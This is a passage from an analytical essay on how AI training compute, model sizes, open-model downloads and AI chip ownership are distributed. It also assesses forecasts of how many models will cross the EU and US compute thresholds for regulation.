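The years that Kumar and Manning set aside weaken this argument a little. They removed the AlphaGo family, DeepMind's Go-playing systems, as outliers and discounted the 2018 share of 78%, which came from a single image-recognition model. Epoch AI also excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred estimate of frontier growth. Including them lowers the estimate for growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Leaving these systems out of a growth trend is reasonable because most of their compute went into simulating games. But researchers studying concentration should be reluctant to drop the largest values, because those values make up the heavy tail.

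Even so, the data for the remaining years look more like a broad distribution with an upper limit than a Pareto tail. Frontier compute has grown roughly four- to five-fold a year, so the largest run in one year is a poor estimate of the next year's limit.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential growth trend to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, took each model's distance from the trend, and rescaled the distances so that the largest equals 1. Removing the trend avoids most of the pooling problem. Epoch calls the histogram "heavy-tailed", with a few models at the frontier and many that used much less compute. In the strict sense, a distribution with a maximum of 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, because its survival function is zero beyond that point. Epoch's description is correct about inequality, where it agrees with Kumar and Manning, but it is not evidence for a Pareto distribution.

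Epoch found that the shape varied considerably from year to year, with no clear trend over time. Using the shape from 2010 instead of 2017's could change the predicted number of models above a compute level by up to a factor of two. Those two years were chosen because they were very different, so most choices would matter less. The variation matters for forecasts of how many models will cross a regulatory threshold, and is a reason not to read much into the exact value of $k$.

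Kumar and Manning considered fitting a standard distribution to each year's models, but modelled the division of compute instead, partly because it was unclear which distribution, if any, fitted well. Their straight lines do not identify the distribution, and neither would a straight line on a survival plot. A wide lognormal also has nearly equal numbers of models in each factor of ten around its median. The evidence for strong skew is good, but no named distribution is as well supported.

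### The gap in language-model sizes

Training compute depends on both a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, so a small model trained on enough data can use more compute than a larger one. Parameter counts are easier to obtain than compute figures when developers publish a model's architecture.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an early study of parameter counts for 238 notable models, found a gap in the distribution of model sizes. Of the 129 models from 2018 to 2022, 102 had at most about 20 billion parameters and 27 had at least about 70 billion, with none in between. Nearly all of the 27 larger models were language models.

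To check whether chance could explain the gap, they assumed that model sizes followed an exponential trend with lognormal variation around it. They simulated the data set 10,000 times and recorded the widest gap with at least ten models on each side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small to measure directly with 10,000 simulations. For language models alone, the probability was 0.02, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence. They also assumed a constant rate of growth, although they found in the same paper that growth had accelerated sharply around 2018.

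Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations. The first was that a single server with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, but a larger model had to be split across several servers. This required a lot of engineering work, and a developer who had done that work had good reason to go well beyond 20 billion. The second was competition with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was ten times as large as any earlier language model. Developers who wanted to beat it tended to build a model of similar size or larger.

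They were not confident in either explanation, and the practitioners they contacted had not mentioned the engineering threshold as a major factor. The data also slightly exaggerated the gap because the dataset included only the largest model from each paper, which left out a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was missing because it did not meet the notability criteria.

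The gap was already narrowing in 2022, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to disappear within a couple of years. Developers have since filled it with models such as Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The gap is still a reason to be careful when fitting smooth curves to model sizes. Developers choose sizes based on their hardware and their rivals' models, and a few dozen such choices can leave clusters and gaps that neither a lognormal nor a power law would predict.

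### The sizes of open models

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide far more data. Their size distribution depends heavily on whether each model counts once or in proportion to its downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the models developers create are larger on average than the models people download, and that the average size of created models is rising faster.

Among model downloads, the top of the size distribution has risen much more than the middle. Between 2023 and 2025 the mean size rose 25-fold, from 827 million to 20.8 billion parameters, while the median rose by a quarter, from 326 million to 406 million. If both distributions were lognormal, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of size would have doubled, from about 1.4 to 2.8.

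A few very large models are a simpler explanation. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and received 2.8% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A model of that size with 2.8% of all downloads would add about 19 billion parameters to the mean, almost all of the 2025 figure. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8% share and the mean are not based on exactly the same downloads.

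Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. The upper tail of model sizes is therefore longer when size is measured by total parameters rather than active ones.

Other data confirm that small models get most of the use. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) found that most of the open models it examined had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and that those with up to 15 billion received about 85% of downloads. The paper suggests that people mainly use models they can run on their own machines.

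*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, lists the most downloaded ones in each size class as of 23 May 2026. The top ten with 1 to 5 billion parameters had about 844 million downloads in total, compared with about 299 million for the top ten with fewer than 1 billion. These totals are consistent with the median of 406 million parameters in Longpre and colleagues' data, because those data include many small models for classifying text and images. The size of a typical open model therefore depends on which kinds of model the analyst includes.

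Longpre and colleagues could read the parameter count directly for only 23.6% of models. They estimated most of the others from file sizes, which raised coverage to 98%. The estimates matched known sizes fairly well ($R^2 = 0.86$), but developers often compress their models, so a small file can still contain many parameters. Such errors hardly affect the contrast between a mean of 20 billion parameters and a median of 400 million, but they could easily distort a test of whether the distribution is lognormal or a power law.

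### How undisclosed sizes limit the evidence

Estimates of training compute are less certain for closed models, and this affects the top of the distribution most. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a high-precision estimate. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no figure. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

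When developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch uses the same confidence labels for all estimates in its database: "confident" if the estimate should be accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

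Errors of a factor of two or three hardly matter for a distribution that spans five orders of magnitude, but they greatly affect the largest model's share. Epoch's figure for Gemini Ultra is one of the low-precision estimates. If the other estimates are right but Gemini Ultra used half as much compute as estimated, its share of the 2023 total would be 23% instead of 37%. If it used twice as much, its share would be 54%. The predicted number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would be ten in the first case and four in the second.

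The 25 models on Epoch's list that have compute estimates are also too few to determine a tail exponent. Maximum likelihood, with a minimum of $10^{25}$ FLOP, gives an exponent of 0.96, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.4. Leaving out Grok-3 raises the estimate to 1.08. So the list cannot show whether a fitted Pareto distribution would have a finite mean, which requires an exponent above 1, even before allowing for errors in the compute estimates or for growth between 2023 and 2025.

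*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the parameter counts of closed models from how accurately they answer factual questions, using 93 open models for calibration. The estimates start at about 9 billion parameters and span a factor of about 580. The 90% prediction band extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of each estimate. The estimates are of "effective" size, meaning the size of an open model with a similar score, and models trained to refuse many questions may be larger than estimated.

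*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised text to estimate minimum sizes for 21 closed models. The minimum exceeds 400 billion parameters for the main Google and Anthropic models but is only about 110 billion for the flagships of OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen. The paper interprets this as a sign that OpenAI and Qwen may have stopped increasing the size of their models. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a model could be much larger than its estimated minimum. For OpenAI, the conclusion also conflicts with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which interprets GPT-5.5 as a real increase in size over the earlier GPT-5 models.

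Neither method can yet establish the shape of the upper tail. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* relies on just two open models of known size for its estimates above about a trillion parameters, and it would have to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate the size of any much larger closed models.

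## How many models will pass a fixed compute threshold?

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight, because it is easier to measure than capability or danger. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The two best-known thresholds are $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office but can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on compute rules, lists the threshold as in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover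 or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold has fared worse in US federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above it, but President Trump revoked the order. The AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export-control rule, also placed requirements on models above the threshold, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold, so forecasts of how many models will pass it still matter to regulators.

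### Why the shape of the distribution matters

A new threshold is usually set near the top of the distribution, so it covers only a handful of models. As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold comes to cover ordinary models too. This has already happened at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning count two notable models above that level at the end of 2020 and 54 at the end of 2023.

The shape of the distribution determines how quickly the count rises. Suppose that training compute has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, and that the whole distribution shifts upwards by a factor of four each year. The number of new models above a fixed threshold would then quadruple every year until the bottom of the tail reached the threshold.

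Kumar and Manning's fit implies much slower growth. With an allocation gradient of $k = 1$, the number of new models above size $m$ in a year is $\ln(M/m)/s$, where $M$ is the largest run and $s$ is its share of the year's training compute. If $M$ grows by a factor $g$ each year and $s$ stays the same, the annual number rises by a fixed amount, $\ln(g)/s$. With $g = 4.1$ and $s = 0.16$, it rises by about nine models each year. The running total therefore grows faster each year, but more slowly than an exponential.

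### How the two forecasts work

Two forecasts from spring 2025 put numbers on this growth. Kumar and Manning start with the total amount of computing available:

1. They project the compute used for all AI work. Historical data suggest that it grows 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean, based on chip supply and use, gives 3.4-fold. They give Dean's figure three times the weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold.
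2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. They draw the largest-model share at random from between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%. This sets the size of the year's largest run.
4. They draw $k$ from between 0.9 and 1.1 and divide the training compute among size classes, each spanning a factor of ten.
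5. They draw models at random from each class until those models have used up the compute assigned to it, then count the models above each threshold.

They repeat the simulation 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

Epoch AI instead starts with the largest training run. It estimates the run's compute by multiplying hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and the cost of the largest training cluster rises from about \$3 billion at the start of 2025 to \$200 billion by 2030.

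Epoch then projects how many notable models developers will release each year, and how many of those will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It expects the number of notable models to grow by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030, and the number above a tenth of the largest run to grow by 11% a year, to 11. Epoch adjusts the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run to match the projected number of models above that level, without changing the total, and then draws each year's models at random from the adjusted distribution.

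Epoch sets the number of models in advance, so its count above a threshold can never exceed the number of notable models released. Kumar and Manning's method has no such limit, because the number of models depends on how many the available compute can train.

Epoch also built a more conservative scenario and a more aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at \$30 billion, and only three models a year come near the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs \$1 trillion by 2030, and developers release 310 notable models that year, 56 of them near the frontier.

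The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because it needs so much electricity. Epoch halved its spending figure from \$2 trillion because the first version needed too much power. The revised version still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while Epoch expects all AI data centres to have around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

### What they predict

The table gives the total number of models above each threshold at the end of each year. Epoch's forecasts are for the start of each year, so its figure for the start of 2027 is in the 2026 row.

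| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above $10^{25}$ (90% interval) | Kumar and Manning, above $10^{26}$ (90% interval) | Epoch AI, above $10^{26}$ (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
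| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The medians are similar for 2025 and 2026 but differ widely by the end of 2027. The ranges are not equivalent, because Kumar and Manning's intervals come from varying the inputs at random, whereas Epoch attaches no probability to its scenarios.

Kumar and Manning's medians follow the simple formula closely. Their median number of new models above $10^{26}$ FLOP is 7 in 2025, then 17, 23 and 34 in the next three years, an average increase of nine a year.

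These figures are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules do not cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model may also have obligations.

### How well they fit past years

Kumar and Manning ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with 24 observed counts, half for fixed thresholds and half for thresholds relative to the frontier. Every count fell within its 90% interval. For example, four models exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the interval was 0 to 5.

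This test was easy, although they call the result considerable evidence for their forecasts. They had chosen the model's settings using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all the test years. Four of the 24 counts were zeros at sizes that no developer had reached, and some intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for an observed count of 54. Their median of 23 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2024 is more persuasive, since Epoch had found 24 and the 2024 data had not gone into the fit. However, they had set the size of the largest model to its estimated value for that result too.

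In a fairer test, Epoch AI held back the later data. Using data up to 2022, its method predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, with an average error of five models. Using data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. Epoch extended the past trend in training compute for these tests, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of its investment forecasts.

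### Which assumptions matter most

Kumar and Manning varied their main assumptions one at a time. The table gives the median totals for the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 81 |
| Every largest-model share from 5% to 50% equally likely | 137 | 68 |
| Equal weight on the two growth rates | 195 | 101 |
| 70% to 90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 105 |
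| $k$ between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | 113 |

The last row matters because $k$ is the assumption most affected by models missing from the database. Integrating the density of models gives almost the same count for $k = 0.6$ and $k = 1$ within a factor of ten of the largest run, but within a factor of 1,000, $k = 0.6$ gives more than three times as many models. By 2028 the $10^{25}$ line will be roughly a factor of 1,000 below the frontier, so the count depends heavily on small models that the database covers poorly.

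If the true value of $k$ is about 0.7, as the rough correction for missing models suggested, 165 is probably much too low as a forecast for all models. (Kumar and Manning also tried values of $k$ from 0.7 to 0.9, but the results they print are identical to those for a larger training share, presumably by mistake.)

Epoch AI found a similar change over time. At first, its count of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP depends mainly on how many models come near the largest run. By 2030 that hardly matters, because $10^{26}$ FLOP is an average size for a notable model. The total number of models and the shape of the distribution then matter more. Investment has a smaller effect, and hardware efficiency and training run length have very little effect.

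### How the forecasts compare with known models

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only two of these models have estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$). The forecasts were for seven or ten by the end of 2025.

The count of two is very uncertain. Epoch rates its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Some of the eight models without an estimate could also be above $10^{26}$. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been anywhere from one to ten, which makes it hard to test a forecast of seven or ten models for six months later.

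The list is also more than a year old, so it can't be used to test the forecasts for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in the following months. That is compatible with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 new models for the whole of 2026.

Future comparisons will need care because Epoch AI has tightened its definition of a notable model. A model that qualifies by citations now needs 5,000 instead of 1,000. One that qualifies by cost must have cost at least \$1 million or 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is more. As the highest cost rises, the new rules may exclude some models above $10^{26}$ FLOP that the old rules would have counted.

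The growth rates behind the forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, close to the 4.6-fold in Epoch's median scenario. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of chips grows at that rate, Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth would require the share used for AI work to rise by about 60% a year, which cannot last long. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than total compute, they will take a larger share of it and leave room for fewer models.

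Developers may also choose to train smaller models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to doubts about ever-larger training runs. Regulation could also encourage developers to train smaller models, an effect that Epoch leaves out of its forecast. *Beyond Training* lists ways to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or spending more compute when the model answers questions. In its example, a capability that would otherwise need $10^{26}$ FLOP of training might need only $10^{24}$. A low count of models above the threshold would then be weak evidence that few models had reached that capability.

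Regulators may know more than the public, since providers have to notify the AI Office, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

### Raising the threshold or tying it to the frontier

The Commission is legally required to update the $10^{25}$ threshold when necessary, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to $10^{26}$ FLOP and review it periodically. Experts and EU governments had also asked for an update, according to Bertuzzi, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

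Raising the threshold tenfold once would delay growth in the number of models it covers by about two years. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 24 models exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP at the end of 2026, almost the same number as exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024. The count above $10^{26}$ continues to lag the count above $10^{25}$ by about two years through 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats $10^{26}$ FLOP as a standard that should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

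Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator resets the threshold every three months to a tenth of the largest run at that point. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed this threshold from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals have lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds between 25 and 35.

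The number is steady because it doesn't depend on the size of the largest run. For $k = 1$, about $2.3/s$ models fall within a factor of ten of that run, whether it uses $10^{26}$ or $10^{28}$ FLOP. With the model's median share of $s = 16\%$, this gives 14 or 15. The stability is therefore an assumption of the model, which draws $s$ from the same range every year. If more developers reach the frontier and $s$ falls, a relative threshold will also cover more models. In Epoch's median scenario, this number grows by 11% a year.

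With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a relative threshold would also exempt a new model trained about 17 months from now with today's record compute. That exemption makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from what a model can do. If capability is the danger, better algorithms make the exemption more worrying, because they let developers get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

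A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run's compute would also depend on a single extreme value, which the developer may not disclose. Of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list, six are above a tenth of Grok-3's compute. If xAI had kept Grok-3 secret, the largest known run would have been Claude Opus 4, and a threshold at a tenth of its estimated compute would have covered 18 of the other 24 models.

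## How concentrated are computing power and the use of AI?

Very large training runs require access to many chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Downloads of open models are less concentrated among the leading developers, but a tiny fraction of the models still accounts for about half of all downloads or more, depending on how researchers count.

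### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so Epoch counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100s. The unit leaves out memory and software, so two chips with the same rating may not be equally useful.

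By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million of these, a quarter of the total. TPUs, which Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of Google's share.

Nvidia makes most of the rest. It does not publish how much each customer buys, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, checks the result against their reported capital spending, and then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. These custom chips make ownership more concentrated. The five companies hold about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips but 71% of the total.

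Epoch AI has also published a lower estimate in its newsletter, putting the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The two sets of figures differ by three or four percentage points, but both show the share rising by seven or eight points in less than two years, so the rise is more certain than the level.

The five hyperscalers' share of all AI chips may be rising more slowly. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to large cloud companies, a group that Epoch interprets as excluding Meta. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the five hyperscalers, including Meta, accounted for only slightly more than 50%, and Nvidia said that its other customers had led growth. A single quarter has little effect on ownership shares, which reflect several years of purchases, but if the five companies' share of new chips stays lower,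 their share of all chips will eventually stop rising.

Chinese companies together held just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share has fallen over time. That figure leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch thinks smugglers brought in the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5% and 13%. The hyperscalers' share would stay the same, because Epoch assumes the smuggled chips came from smaller buyers.

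### Do the owners follow the rank-size rule?

Under the rank-size rule, the second-largest case is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. This rule corresponds to a power law with a tail exponent of 1. For a power law with tail exponent $a$, the typical size at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-1/a}$, which becomes $1/r$ when $a = 1$.

The table applies the rule to Google's 5 million. The combined estimate for ranks 2 to 5 is 71% of 20 million, minus Google's share.

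| Rank | Owner | Epoch's estimate (million H100-equivalents) | Rank-size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 5 | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 7 | xAI | 0.55 | 0.71 |

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fits the rule almost exactly. Epoch thinks it is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. xAI's rank is less certain, since a company that Epoch doesn't track separately could own more. But the four companies between Google and CoreWeave hold 43% more than the rule predicts, and replacing 71% with two-thirds would still leave them 30% above the prediction. Microsoft buys far more from Nvidia than Meta does, so Meta probably ranks third at best. The rule predicts only 1.7 million for third place, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta alone at 2.3 million.

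Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because five values are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. If the minimum is known and the estimated exponent is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 2.05, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

Distributions without heavy tails can produce similar rankings too. If someone repeatedly drew five values from an exponential distribution and ranked them, the average values at each rank would be in the ratio 100 : 56 : 34 : 20 : 9, while the rank-size rule gives 100 : 50 : 33 : 25 : 20. The top three values are nearly the same, and random variation between samples would hide most of the difference in the other two.

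The estimates are not independent measurements either. To reconcile its sources, Epoch set its estimates of Nvidia spending by Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital spending, and then raised Oracle's figure somewhat. It also treated Amazon and Google almost alike. Any regular pattern among the five would partly reflect these choices. Epoch reports only shares and capacities, and does not claim that they follow a power law.

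The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is more useful here than a power-law exponent. Epoch's numbers imply an HHI for chip ownership between 0.12 and 0.15, depending on how the 6.9 million chips not owned by Google or Meta are divided among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Ownership is as concentrated as in a market with seven or eight equal owners, and its HHI is about ten times that of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face.

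The wider cloud market, most of which is unrelated to AI, also departs from the rank-size rule. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* cites Synergy Research Group's market shares for the third quarter of 2025: 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. Google was nearly four times as large as fourth-placed Alibaba, whose share was therefore a little over 3%. Given Amazon's 29%, the rule predicts 14.5% for Microsoft, 9.7% for Google and 7.3% for Alibaba, so Microsoft and Google are larger than predicted and Alibaba is much smaller.

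Amazon's share of the cloud market had fallen from just under 34% three years earlier, while Microsoft and Google were gaining share. A market can therefore become more concentrated in a group of companies while the largest of them loses share.

### Who uses the chips

The companies that own the most chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch attributes it to the cloud companies in its ownership data. For example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch counts these as Amazon's, although Anthropic uses much of the campus.

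Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column compares each median estimate with 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's rough estimate of the chips then in operation.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of operating chips |
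|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five developers used about 38% of the roughly 16 million operating chips, while the five largest owners held 71% of all chips sold. The 16 million figure assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the five developers' share rises to 51%. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five developers probably used less than half.

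These developers are much closer in size than the rank-size rule predicts. SpaceXAI, in fifth place, used 35% as much as OpenAI, whereas the rule would give 20%. The order is also uncertain, because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely. These five estimates cannot support a meaningful power-law fit, and Epoch does not attempt one.

Epoch chose the five because they develop frontier models, so they may not be the five largest users of AI chips. Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and outside estimates from mid-2025 split its computing power about evenly between these recommendations and frontier AI. Half of Meta's 2.3 million is about as much as Anthropic used in total. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller developers' language models, open models, image and video generators, and scientific and robotics software, but Epoch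 does not attempt a full breakdown.

The estimates also leave out some use of the developers' models. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft supplies the chips, and OpenAI's figures presumably exclude them. Including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and Epoch considers 50% an upper bound.

The leading AI developers are using a growing share of the world's computing power for AI. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power more than quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled, so OpenAI went from using about 6% of all chips sold to about 9%. Anthropic was probably growing even faster.

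Epoch illustrates where this could lead with a hypothetical in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use each year, while the total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five. After that, the two companies couldn't expand much faster than the supply of chips, because their share would have almost no room to grow.

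Epoch doubts that chip supply could grow fast enough to sustain their fourfold annual growth. Once they used most of the world's chips, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps \$1 trillion in 2027. The illustration is mainly useful for showing that the trend can't continue indefinitely, since no share can pass 100%.

Computing power can move from one developer to another without a change in who owns the chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to \$15 billion a year. The deal moved computing power from the smallest of the five developers to a larger one.

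### Downloads of open models

Hugging Face provides much more data than the chip market, with hundreds of thousands of models instead of a handful of companies. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) covered the 348,181 models on the site in October 2023 and found that 71% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. The site has grown more than fivefold since then, so these figures are out of date.

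Other activity on the site was less concentrated. The top 10% of models accounted for 80% of discussions, and the top 30% accounted for 80% of commits (saved changes to a model's files). Commits were therefore spread more evenly than under the 80/20 rule, although they came from the same models as the downloads.

Osborne and colleagues also looked at which models were used in Spaces, the demonstration apps that Hugging Face hosts. At least half of the models in use appeared in only one app, while the most popular, Stable Diffusion 1.5, appeared in 1,747. The gap between developers was much smaller. Of the 100 models used in the most apps, Meta had made eight and Google seven.

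The study calls these patterns Pareto distributions but did not test for a power law. It used summary statistics, correlations and a test comparing models with different licences. Because 71% of the values are zero, a power law could at most describe the models above some minimum value.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads. They also found that 52 of 4,121 base models were the source of 80% of the fine-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further.

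Bhandari and colleagues compare the concentration of model downloads with the 80/20 rule, but it is far more extreme, with the top 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80% of downloads. Applying the top-share formula to these figures gives a tail exponent of about 1.03. That estimate is badly wrong for a sample of this size, because the formula assumes an unlimited population. If the model at rank $r$ had downloads proportional to $r^{-1/1.03}$, the top 249 would hold only about 39% of the total. For them to hold 80%, the exponent would have to be about 0.8, and a power law with an exponent that low has an infinite mean.

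If downloads followed a power law with an exponent of 0.8, the leading model alone would also typically have about a fifth of all downloads. The leader had 9% in Friedman's sample from July 2026 and only 2.9% in the filtered counts of Longpre and colleagues, which cover the five years to August 2025. The comparison is loose because these studies cover different periods and count downloads differently, but it agrees with the bend in Friedman's data. Bhandari and colleagues report the skew without fitting a power law to it.

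### What counts as a download

The 2,875 leading models in Longpre and colleagues' data account for only about half of all downloads, whereas just 249 models account for 80% in the other study. Part of the difference arises because the studies cover different periods and chose models differently, but much of it probably comes from automated downloads.

Software often downloads a model without anyone intending to use it. For instance, the developers' tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically download a small Meta model called OPT-125M each time they run. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else. Raw download counts don't distinguish these downloads from those by new users, so a few models that appear in popular software or its tests can top the rankings.

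Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download of a model per user per day, so 1,000 fetches of a model by one user's program in a day count as one download rather than 1,000. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. Dropping these models lowers the Gini coefficient but hardly affects the HHI.

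A model's age also affects its download count, because older models have had longer to accumulate downloads and to be built into other people's software. Even after removing repeated downloads, Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023. For many of their results, they therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

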